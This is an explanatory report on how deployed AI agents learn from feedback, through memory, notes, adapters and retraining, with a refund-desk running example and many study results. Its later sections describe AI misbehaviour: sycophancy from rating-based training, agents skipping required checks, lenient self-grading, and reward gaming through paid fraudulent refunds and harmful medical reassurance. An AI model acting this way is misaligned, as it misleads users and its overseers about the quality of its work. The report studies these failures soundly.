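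The agent first made 16 scored attempts at each task. It then learned from them and made another 16 unscored attempts for practice. Each score therefore measured how much the agent had learned from earlier tasks.

The in-context agents kept their weights frozen and reread up to about 76,000 tokens of transcripts from past attempts. The best of four rules for choosing transcripts kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more when the space was full. Other agents learned by training an adapter with either GRPO or SDPO, a self-distillation method. In SDPO, a copy of the model receives extra information, such as a successful attempt, and the agent learns to match the copy's predictions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

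| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts (best rule) | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Transcripts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Transcripts alone raised the mean by 20.6 points, and GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. Combining them raised it by 2.2 points more than transcripts alone, but this extra gain is less certain. The combination did slightly worse than transcripts alone in one of the five orders, and it lowered the AppWorld score. However, adding GRPO raised the mean by 1.1 to 6.3 points under each of the four rules for choosing transcripts.

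The database had the most tasks and was the only environment where GRPO alone did slightly better than the best transcript rule. Limited space may be one reason. Under a rule that discarded the oldest transcripts first, the agent reached the last database task with transcripts from only about 19 of the 43 earlier tasks. For xarray, it had about 6 of 21. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that longer sequences of tasks, or better ways of selecting and compressing memories, could change how the two methods compare. The experiment also did not include short lessons or a search function, which the shop would need because it has too many tickets to keep full transcripts.

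Most deployments also get far less feedback than these agents did. Each method based on GRPO or transcripts used 32 graded attempts per task, or 3,488 attempts for one pass through the 109 tasks. The extra attempts helped the in-context agents too. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including at least one success, which can go into the store. A live refund ticket allows only one attempt, so GRPO has no other attempts at that ticket to compare it with.

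### Checks that the in-context agents skipped

The agents with transcripts finished faster, partly because they already had information about their environment. In AppWorld, they almost stopped looking up how the apps worked. But they also skipped checks that the current task required. As the database agents gained experience, they more often submitted a repaired query without first running anything on the database.

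Adding GRPO brought back many of these checks, while the agents continued to save time on familiar lookups. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four roommates. In the first attempt with transcripts alone, it requested $31.25 from each of the other three and finished. With transcripts and GRPO, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and verified the three requests before finishing. Across 16 attempts, the agent inspected the final result 44% of the time with GRPO, up from 6%, and succeeded 16 times, up from 10.

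Agents that checked more didn't always succeed more often. On one database task, agents with transcripts and GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and succeeded twice, while agents with transcripts and SDPO never ran one and succeeded six times. Mirtaheri and colleagues say their observations don't establish what caused the gains.

The refund agent could pick up the same habit. After reading dozens of transcripts in which a late parcel led to a refund, it might approve the next refund without opening the order. The shop could prevent this without training by making the payment tool reject any refund until the agent has looked up the delivery date.

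### Learning from one attempt per task

Weight updates clearly performed better in a different comparison, reported in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system trains an adapter on live attempts while the agent keeps working. The agent, running on Qwen3-8B, had to follow a system prompt with several rules while another model tried to make it break one. The attacker could send up to three messages per scenario and adapted after each failure. The agent faced each of 100 scenarios once, in five groups of 20.

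Each scenario allowed only one attempt, so Fallah and colleagues ruled out GRPO and used three methods that can learn from single attempts. The system stored recent attempts and reused them in several updates. In the table, forgetting is the average drop from the best score on an earlier group of scenarios to the final score on that group.

| Method | Final success rate, all groups | Success rate on groups not yet met | Forgetting, points |
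|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Past feedback in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO learned from pass-or-fail results alone. SDPO also received written feedback, such as a note that a message was an attack and that the system prompt takes priority. The final success rates include scenarios the adapters had trained on, so the middle column better indicates performance on new cases.

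The two studies probably disagree because their agents had different things to learn. A transcript can show the xarray agent where a function is or the AppWorld agent how to call a tool. In the attack scenarios, the rules changed each time, so the agent needed a general habit of following the system prompt despite pressure from the user. The in-context agent was also weaker in CLaaS, where it had only 20,000 tokens of context and its record of past attacks and verdicts left out its own replies. SDPO was the best weight-update method here and the worst in the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues, so neither ranking reliably predicts which method will work best on a new task.

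Online training was also sensitive to its settings. When the learning rate was too high, the agent's behaviour collapsed within the first 20 to 40 scenarios. REINFORCE++ improved when the system reused each attempt for up to 25 updates but collapsed at 50. The researchers tuned the settings by hand for each method. A company that did this tuning on live tickets would be experimenting on its customers. The LARC replay described earlier also shows that learning from late results can make a system perform worse than leaving it unchanged.

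Some methods update the weights during a single conversation. In Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, the update follows each answer that the user marks as wrong. If the answer had probability p, the new target is

p × e^(−1/β) / [1 − (1 − e^(−1/β)) × p],

where a smaller β makes the correction stronger. With p = 0.4 and β = 1, the target is about 0.20. All other answers become about 34% more likely, whether they are right or wrong.

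*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (2025) describes BiTTA, a method that updates an image classifier using feedback on whether its labels were right. BiTTA requests feedback on the images with the most uncertain predictions. For other images, it randomly switches off parts of the network and learns from whether the prediction stays the same. It still adapted well with fewer training passes, but it used more memory than the methods it was compared with. Labelling an image is a single decision, so these results are weak evidence about tasks such as a refund ticket that takes forty steps and gets a verdict two weeks later.

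### Training a model to use its notes

The shop could also keep its rules in text and train the model to use them better. Engram, a company that works on AI memory, tested this approach on a simulated law firm, a simulated office-supplies business and its own workspace (*Learning in a world of notes*, 2026). A separate agent wrote the notes. Engram then used GRPO to train an adapter on tasks that didn't appear in the final tests, while keeping the notes and prompt fixed.

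Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points over the untrained model, which had the same notes and a prompt that GEPA had already tuned. It cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes. After 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, the trained model still did better than the untrained one, which suggests that it had learned how to search and check the notes rather than what they contained. The shop could likewise change its return window in the notes without retraining the model. These are a company's tests of its own approach, but the comparison is unusually clear because both models used the same notes.

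*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternated between changing the weights and rewriting the code around the model. Each cycle trained a small Qwen3.5 model on its own successful attempts, and then a coding agent searched for a better program to run it. Training the weights took about 16,000 to 19,000 tasks per subject, but comparing programs took only 256.

Whether changing the code or training the weights helped more depended on the subject. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, changing the code matched the best training result with about 6% as many attempts. Much of the gain came from better retrieval, since the share of attempts that found a document with the answer rose from 27% to 61%. On competition maths, changing only the code scored 0.4%, training only the weights scored 15.4%, and alternating between the two scored 24.8%. The untrained model usually ran out of space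 before it gave an answer, and no change to the code could prevent this. After a little training, the same kind of search for code changes began to help.

Across the two subjects and a set of chess puzzles, alternating between training and code changes beat the better method alone by 7.7 to 10.1 points. Doing all the training first and all the code changes afterwards worked less well, because the model had adapted to code that then changed. The reported scores are each method's best on the test questions during its run, so they are probably too high.

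In a similar study, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), training beat prompt writing by a wide margin on CodeIO, which tests reasoning about programs. The original model scored 22.8%, compared with 30.2% when given a GEPA prompt and 41.4% after reinforcement learning. Alternating between prompt and weight updates reached 43.7%, while writing the prompt once and then training reached only 41.5%. Training therefore has an advantage when the model lacks a skill and developers can grade thousands of attempts, but text is better for supplying a missing fact that fits in a few lines.

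### Forgetting, privacy and undoing mistakes

The options also differ in what it takes to run them and to correct them later.

| | Text around a frozen model | Online adapter | Offline retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One ticket can yield a lesson | A steady stream of verdicts | Often thousands of graded attempts |
| Time until a lesson takes effect | The next request | Seconds or minutes after a verdict | Days to months |
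| Later requests | Longer input | Normal input, but possibly special hosting | Normal input, but possibly special hosting |
| Space | Limited by context and search | No added text, but new lessons can overwrite old ones | No added text, but new lessons can overwrite old ones |
| Undoing one lesson | Delete the text | Usually return to an older adapter | Restore an older model or retrain |
| New base model | Reuse the text after testing it | Train again | Train again |

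Training a model on new tasks can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A frozen model keeps its original abilities, but the system around it can still forget. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) applied eight methods to tool use, then financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA's score on the financial questions rose by almost 40% while it worked on them, then fell nearly back to its starting level after GEPA rewrote the prompt for biology. Only one method, which trained the weights by self-distillation, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

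The shop can reduce this kind of forgetting by keeping separate instructions for each type of ticket, but it has less control over what an adapter forgets. Harrington and colleagues also tested learning facts that had changed on Wikipedia. GRPO adapted best but was sensitive to noisy rewards, and the shop's verdicts would certainly be noisy.

Text is much easier to inspect than an adapter's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes rule files for coding agents that developers read and edit as a project changes. Staff can find the line about delivery dates and correct it. If that rule were in an adapter, they couldn't locate it and could only test how the model behaves. The shop could remove the whole adapter to get the original model back, but it would lose the good lessons along with the bad one.

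*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, meaning the safety reviews, integration tests and approvals that apply to one exact set of weights. Changing a prompt also calls for new tests, as the previous section explained, but a shop that leaves the weights alone can still rely on the supplier's tests of the model itself.

Neither approach guarantees privacy. A stored transcript could reveal one customer's address in another customer's conversation, so the shop should remove personal details and control which notes the system can retrieve for each ticket. If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, it can delete the stored text, but a trained model may have memorised some of it, and the only reliable remedy may be to train again without that customer's tickets.

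Text also carries over to a new model more easily than an adapter, which fits one particular set of weights. The banking lessons described earlier helped a model that hadn't written them. A team that switches models every six months would have to retrain its adapter each time or keep using the old model.

### How retraining on user feedback went wrong at OpenAI

Retraining on user feedback can also teach a model unwanted behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

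OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial on its own. The new reward, based on user ratings, probably made the problem worse because such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

The tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. A live comparison that uses the same ratings as training can't show that those ratings reward the wrong thing.

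The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. So even a company that trains its own models made its first repair by changing the prompt. The refund shop could make the same mistake by training on customer ratings.

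### Deciding whether to train

The shop could decide in this order:

1. Improve the prompt, notes and code first, and test them on old tickets. The WHALE results suggest that a short search of this kind is a cheap way to find out what limits the system.
2. Read the remaining failures. If the agent lacked a fact or rule, add it as text. If it had the right rule and ignored it, try enforcing the rule in code.
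3. Consider training only if a general weakness remains, such as poor searching or a habit of skipping checks.
4. Confirm that the shop can change the weights, repeat tasks in a sandbox and grade the results accurately. GRPO needs all three.
5. Estimate whether training would pay for itself.
6. Train an adapter offline with the notes in place. Compare it with the frozen model using the same notes, then release it gradually.

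For the estimate, suppose the agent makes ten model calls per ticket and reading text costs $1 per million tokens. Adding 2,000 tokens of lessons to every call costs 2 cents per ticket. Adding 75,000 tokens of transcripts costs 75 cents. Suppose also that the trained model succeeds equally often without this text, costs the same to run and never needs retraining. Then

tickets needed to break even = cost of training / cost of the added text per ticket.

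A small training run might use 1,000 old tickets, with 16 attempts at each and 5,000 generated tokens per attempt, for a total of 80 million tokens. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) estimates that GRPO takes about 10N operations per generated token for a model with N weights: 2N to generate the token, 2N to recompute its probability and 6N to update the weights. Reading a token takes about 2N operations, so training costs about five times as much per token, or $400 for this run. *sGPO* (2026) uses a more conservative estimate of 12N, which would raise the cost to $480. Neither figure includes staff time, grading or testing.

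Larger training runs cost much more. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* estimates that training 32-billion-weight maths agents with published methods cost $10,000 to $20,000, compared with $18 for its own text-based learning on a different, larger model.

| Text added to each call | To repay a $400 run | To repay a $10,000 run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens of lessons | 20,000 tickets (20 weeks) | 500,000 tickets (almost 10 years) |
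| 75,000 tokens of transcripts | 533 tickets (4 days) | 13,300 tickets (13 weeks) |

These assumptions favour training. If caching cut the cost of the added text by 80%, each period would be five times as long. The trained model may also still need the text. Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the transcripts from agents that had trained with them, and in all eight comparisons the agents did worse on tasks they had already met. If the adapted model needed its own GPU at $2 an hour, that would cost $336 a week, or 34 cents per ticket. The shop would never recover that cost, because removing the lessons would save only 2 cents per ticket.

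A difference in success rate could matter more than the cost of the text. Suppose the trained model resolved two more tickets in every hundred and each failed ticket cost $5 in staff time. The shop would save $100 a week, which is five times what it spends on the 2,000 tokens of lessons but still less than the GPU costs. A shop with 10,000 tickets a week would save $1,000, and training could be the cheaper option if one GPU could handle all the tickets.

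## How wrong and outdated lessons persist

The shop can delete a stored lesson more easily than it can retrain a model, but first it has to notice that the lesson is wrong. That can be hard because the agent's lessons affect which results it gets next. If the agent learns to refuse all late returns of electrical goods, it stops collecting evidence about what happens when it approves them.

The agent can record a failure as a success, abandon a method that works, keep a rule after the facts have changed, or distort its lessons by copying and summarising them. Each problem leaves different signs in the logs.

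### Failures stored as successes

False successes make up a larger share of the log when real successes are rare, as the earlier banking example showed. Suppose the refund agent resolves only 20% of disputes over damaged goods, and the shop's success signal marks 10% of the failures as successes. For every 1,000 disputes, the log will then contain 200 real successes and 80 false ones, so about 29% of the recorded successes will be false.

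Models that grade their own work can be much more lenient than that. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), three models answered factual questions and graded their own answers without an answer key. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. If the grader in the example above accepted 54% of wrong answers, more than two-thirds of the stored successes would be false.

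False entries can also cause further failures, some of which the grader then accepts. Asadolahi and colleagues model this loop with two equations:

e = e₀ + κp

q = eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s].

p is the share of trusted entries that are wrong, e₀ is the agent's failure rate with a clean store, and κ measures how much wrong entries raise that rate. The grader accepts a share ℓ of failures and a share s of successes, and q is the share of newly trusted entries that are wrong. κ was about 0.38 for an agent that wrote database queries.

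Suppose an agent with that κ fails on 40% of tasks when its store has no wrong entries, and its grader accepts every success and 54% of failures. At first, 26% of new entries are wrong. As the agent uses them, the wrong share rises and levels off at about 40%, and the failure rate at 55%. If the grader accepts only 10% of failures, the wrong share rises only from 6.3% to 6.9%, so the loop is dangerous mainly when the grader accepts many failures.

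A stronger judge may not help, because it can make the same mistakes as the first one. When three GPT-5.4 models all agreed about a stored answer, they were right only 21% of the time. Using a checker that looked up outside evidence to lower suspect scores raised the correlation between the scores and the truth from 0.22 to 0.81. With the largest GPT-5.4 model, the correlation was 0.32.

On the database task, the agent scored 52.4% with no memory and slightly better, 54.0%, with inflated self-graded memory. It scored 56.9% when it lowered its trust in suspect entries.

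One bad lesson can make an agent fail several related tasks. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's popular code repositories. None qualified in the first task, so the right answer was "N/A". The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer, and it wrote a lesson to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks where repositories qualified, the agent retrieved the lesson, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. In a later version, the researchers excluded lucky successes and withheld the answer from the model that wrote the lessons, and the agent succeeded every time. They made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

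If a lesson has a good recorded success rate in the shop's logs but poor results in the hand-graded sample, this suggests that some of the recorded successes are false. The shop should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the judgment of the agent or a similar model, such as whether the payment arrived.

A test set could include a case that no correct system can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a set of 47 contract checks in which one case mistakenly required the agent to report a full stop as a fatal violation, so a perfect score would have meant that something was wrong with the grading. The same paper describes a data-import bug that labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting a missing tax clause.

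### Good options abandoned after bad luck

A prompt that resolves 65% of tickets has a 4.3% chance (0.35³) of failing on its first three tickets. If the shop tries 20 such prompts a year and drops any that fail all three, it will lose about one good prompt a year.

A greedy rule, which always uses the option with the best record so far, may never retry a prompt that did badly at first by chance, as in the earlier example with three prompts. If a prompt did well at first by chance, the shop keeps using it, and its measured success rate falls towards the true one.

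Written lessons can have a similar effect. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools, one with a success rate of 80% to 93% and the other with 50% to 70%. Each model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. In a new session, the same model then saw the lesson, the latest result and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

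The effect varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Some of these choices may have been reasonable caution, since a recent failure can mean that a tool is broken. The lesson raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by about 18 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and by only about 4 when it included a statement that they were. In the reverse case, a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

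When Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing lessons to tell the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, and letting the model conclude that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change made much difference for Mistral Large 4. The experiment tested one lesson at a time, so it doesn't show how much damage such lessons do as they build up.

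The shop can find abandoned options by listing every prompt or tool with few verdicts and no recent use. It could give these options 20 of its 1,000 weekly tickets. If all 20 go to one retired prompt that is 10 percentage points worse than the current one, this causes about two extra failures a week. After ten weeks, the shop will know the retired prompt's success rate to within about 7 points.

### Rules that stop being true

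Concept drift can leave a memory store full of outdated lessons that are still easy to find. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, a lesson about the old window will still match every ticket about a late return.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to different kinds of memory after such a change. In the simulation, an agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. For the first 80 tasks, its stored experience remained a good guide. For the next 40, a different tool was right, and the agent had to find this out from its results.

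| Memory | Success rate after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only: keep every entry in use | 0.21 |
| Replace an entry after a new success | 0.21 |
| None | 0.31 |
| Clear everything after a detected failure | 0.80 |
| TEPA: retire contradicted entries | 0.95 |

The agent performed worse with memory than without it. Replacing old entries didn't help, because the old entry kept leading the agent to the wrong tool. As with the abandoned prompt, the agent had stopped trying the alternative, so it never had a new success to save.

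TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the claim about that subject. It counts how many later results support the entry (s) and how many contradict it (f). It retires the entry if (s + 1) / (s + f + 2) falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if there are at least three recent results and fewer than 34% of them support it. TEPA moves retired entries to an archive that ordinary searches skip, and can restore them if they become true again.

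The rule about recent results matters because a long record of success is slow to change. An entry with 40 supporting results and none against it would need 95 contradictions before the first rule retired it. The shop should likewise look for lessons with a good overall record but several recent failures.

These results come from idealised tests in which a fixed program made the choices and each entry had exactly the right key. With 20% of the keys corrupted, TEPA's success rate after the reversal fell to 0.78. In another test, where users' preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 0.14 after the change, compared with 0.84 for no memory and 0.87 for a version of TEPA that tried out entries before using them. Over the whole test, that version did no better than no memory, so it had only removed the harm caused by outdated entries.

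When new facts arrived as plain statements, simply replacing the old ones worked as well as TEPA. Both scored 0.89, compared with 0.58 for append-only memory. On questions that combined several facts, TEPA scored only 0.04 and append-only memory only 0.08.

### Copied errors and lossy summaries

Agents tend to copy what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. This behavior, which they call experience-following, helps when the stored output is correct but also leads agents to repeat stored mistakes.

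The three agents tested ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini. One queried hospital records, one planned short stretches of driving, and one identified network attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly. The strict check compared each output with the known answer.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
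| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that passed the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict check, then delete unused entries | 39.0 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Strict check, then delete entries with poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

For two of the agents, storing every run was clearly worse than adding none. To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples, but replaced the agent's own routes in them with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every run or only those a model approved, but closed when it used the strict check.

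An error may survive even after the operator deletes the lesson that contained it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen. A wrong lesson affects how the agent handles a task, the system stores the transcript, and a model later repeats the mistake in a new lesson based on that transcript.

To test for this effect, they flagged lessons associated with lower success when used, then identified later lessons that came from runs using them. In most of the six settings, these later lessons were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. However, agents may have retrieved certain lessons on harder tasks, so the evidence is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

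A model can also leave out a lesson's conditions when it writes the lesson down. Human annotators in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) found cases where an agent had learned to go back before starting a new search, but stored a rule to always go back from a results page. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many lessons helped with closely related tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, and that broad, vague lessons did the most harm.

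Repeated summarising also removes correct details. Many agents use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary when the model's context fills up. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary 37 times shorter. Working from the summary, Claude could answer only 40% of questions about the facts. For the other 60%, it replied that it didn't have the information.

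The loss was harder to notice when it affected instructions. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project rules in a long conversation, such as allowing seven retries instead of the usual three. After one round of compaction, 91% of the rules remained, falling to 62% after two rounds and 46% after three. The model still responded with full confidence while breaking the rules it had lost. Nobody asks about a rule on every task, so nothing prompts the model to report that the rule is missing.

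Corrections from staff may be especially likely to be lost. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 62% of general knowledge survived three rounds of compaction, but only 36% of corrections to procedures did.

Keeping important facts outside the conversation avoids this. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had ten facts saved as notes, and software put them back into its context after each compaction. The agent could report all ten at the end, although 85 of its 138 summaries contained none of them.

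Every way of storing lessons is prone to some kind of loss. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which runs memory systems through 50 sessions and regularly tests their recall of earlier information. The table shows losses by the last session for five of the ten systems, all using the model GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Facts no longer stored | Accuracy lost to similar entries, points | Changed facts answered with an old value | Extra facts lost after a change of model, points |
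|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw history | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 | 35% | 1 |
| Notes the agent manages | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18 |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24 |
| Consolidating memory | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1 |

The search system kept everything but often answered with outdated values, while the consolidating memory stayed current but lost nearly all the facts the benchmark asked about. The search system's errors were also hard to notice because, as similar entries accumulated, the older model GPT-4o mini rarely gave "I don't know" as an answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. The shop could catch such failures by asking its agent the same 20 questions every week, such as how long customers have to return December orders.

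### Is the problem the world, the customers or the agent?

A success rate can fall for reasons other than faulty memory. The environment may have changed, for instance if a courier stopped reporting delivery dates. Customers may have started sending more difficult disputes, or the system itself may have changed.

To find out, the shop can use the stateless baseline described earlier, as long as the baseline's model version, prompt and tools stay fixed from launch. The shop also needs a fixed set of old tickets that it can replay in the sandbox and whose correct handling hasn't changed. The table shows what to expect.

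| What happened | Baseline on live tickets | Learning agent on live tickets | Learning agent on the fixed tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers send more hard cases | Falls overall, but steady within each type of ticket | Falls by a similar amount | Steady |
| A courier stops reporting delivery dates | Falls on tickets that need the dates | Falls on the same tickets | Steady |
| The shop shortens its return window | Steady, if it reads the current policy | Falls on late returns | Steady |
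| The memory store deteriorates | Steady | Falls | Falls |

In *TEPA*'s preference test, the baseline agent with no memory scored 0.84 after the preferences reversed, the same as over the whole test. The tasks had not become harder, so the memory must have caused the drop to 0.14 in the agent that used it.

A change in what users ask for may do less damage than a change in the facts, because old lessons become irrelevant rather than wrong. Xiong and colleagues sorted the hospital and driving tasks into three groups and gave the agents one group at a time. With strict checks on what went into memory, success rates generally stayed close to what they were without the shift.

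A new model version needs its own comparison because it changes both the baseline and the learning agent. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the old model. The shop could do the same by running the old and new models on separate copies of its memory store.

The live baseline will detect only large problems quickly, because a month of results from 5% of tickets measures its success rate only to within about 6 points. The fixed tickets can show a smaller decline sooner because the shop can replay the same ones every week.

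### How well the remedies have been tested

The best-supported remedy is to store only experience that has passed a reliable check. Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, and all three performed better with a strict check than when they stored everything. Waiting for the success-or-failure verdict before saving a lesson makes such a check possible, but there is less evidence about the effect of the delay itself. Tablan and colleagues' system waits for the verdict, but they didn't compare this with saving lessons immediately.

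Experiments also strongly support retiring contradicted entries, though most were simulations where the conflicts were obvious. The refund agent's lessons are ordinary sentences, so the shop would first need a reliable way to tell that "approve within 30 days" and "refuse after 14 days" concern the same rule.

Xiong and colleagues found that deleting entries with poor results worked well when the verdicts were accurate. When a model was the judge, deletion lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it removed good entries that the model had misjudged.

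Some kinds of expiry work better than others. Deleting entries that the agent hadn't used recently shrank the stores by 60% to 83% with little loss of accuracy, but a wrong rule that the agent kept using would survive. Favouring newer entries didn't help in *TEPA*, where it scored about 0.21 after the reversal, the same as append-only memory. Neither study tested putting an expiry date on an individual lesson, such as 31 January for the December return window. That should be safe when the shop knows the date, but it wouldn't help with an unexpected change.

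The bandit methods described earlier give good theoretical support for continued exploration, but there is less evidence for it in memory systems. Wang and colleagues used a selector that chose between showing an agent past transcripts and writing temporary advice from them. The selector used a UCB-style rule that gave slightly less weight to older results. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the agent solved 96.0% of ALFWorld tasks, more than with random choice or any fixed kind of advice. It solved 88.7% without the discount for older results and 87.3% with a faster discount. The experiment didn't test the exploration bonus separately.

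The same system discarded its advice after each task and kept only the transcripts and results. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, it averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that reused transcripts directly and 49.0% for one that stored written lessons. But in the experiments described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues found that written strategies beat transcripts. Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of learning, which may have given bad lessons more time to spread, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

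Recording where each lesson came from (its provenance) is still mostly a proposal. Zahn and Chana's alternative to summaries stores each fact as a separate record with its source. It answered every test question about single facts correctly, but the tests measured retrieval and didn't check whether the sources helped anyone repair a mistake. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes MemTX, a system that records sources and dependencies and lets an agent save a claim without yet treating it as true.

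Provenance would still help the shop when it finds a wrong lesson. Suppose the agent used the lesson on 40 tickets and later wrote three new lessons from those tickets. With a record of these links, staff could remove the original, hold back the other three until someone had checked them, and contact any of the 40 customers who were wrongly refused. Without that record, they could delete the original but would have to search all the stored lessons for the other three.

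## How pursuing recorded success can weaken safety

An agent can become less safe even when every lesson in its memory store is accurate and up to date. The shop's success signal measures whether tickets get resolved, but it reveals little about whether the agent checks who is asking, keeps one customer's address from another, or refuses requests it should refuse. An agent that learns only from this signal can resolve more tickets while becoming less careful, even if nobody attacks it or changes its weights.

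Sometimes the agent learns to game the measure. Suppose the shop counts a ticket as a success if it stays closed for 14 days. A fraudster who gets a refund never reopens the ticket, so every fraudulent claim the agent pays is logged as a success, and a lesson to pay such claims would have a high recorded success rate.

The agent can also drift towards acting when it should refuse, even if every verdict is correct. Suppose staff catch and correctly log every fraud. Of 1,000 weekly tickets, 990 are honest and ten are fraudulent. At launch, the agent resolves 70% of the honest tickets and refuses all ten frauds, for a success rate of 70.3%. After months of storing lessons about how to complete refunds, it resolves 72% of the honest tickets and pays all ten frauds, yet its success rate rises to 71.3%. A better success signal would reduce the gaming but wouldn't prevent this drift, because ordinary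 work includes so few cases where the agent should stop.

### Learning to please the rating

A frozen model can learn reward hacking from the feedback in its input. *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) described this, and *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) made a similar argument about models that start out honest. A memory store makes the problem last longer, because a trick that worked on one ticket stays available for later ones.

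*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harm that arises from an agent's own learning "misevolution". One of its experiments closely resembles the refund desk. A customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored its actions along with the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it can't establish how often because it tested only one agent on ten queries.

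In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models as memories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the user or the company. No model did so without the histories. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories to make the bad choice look successful, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often agents would learn such habits on their own.

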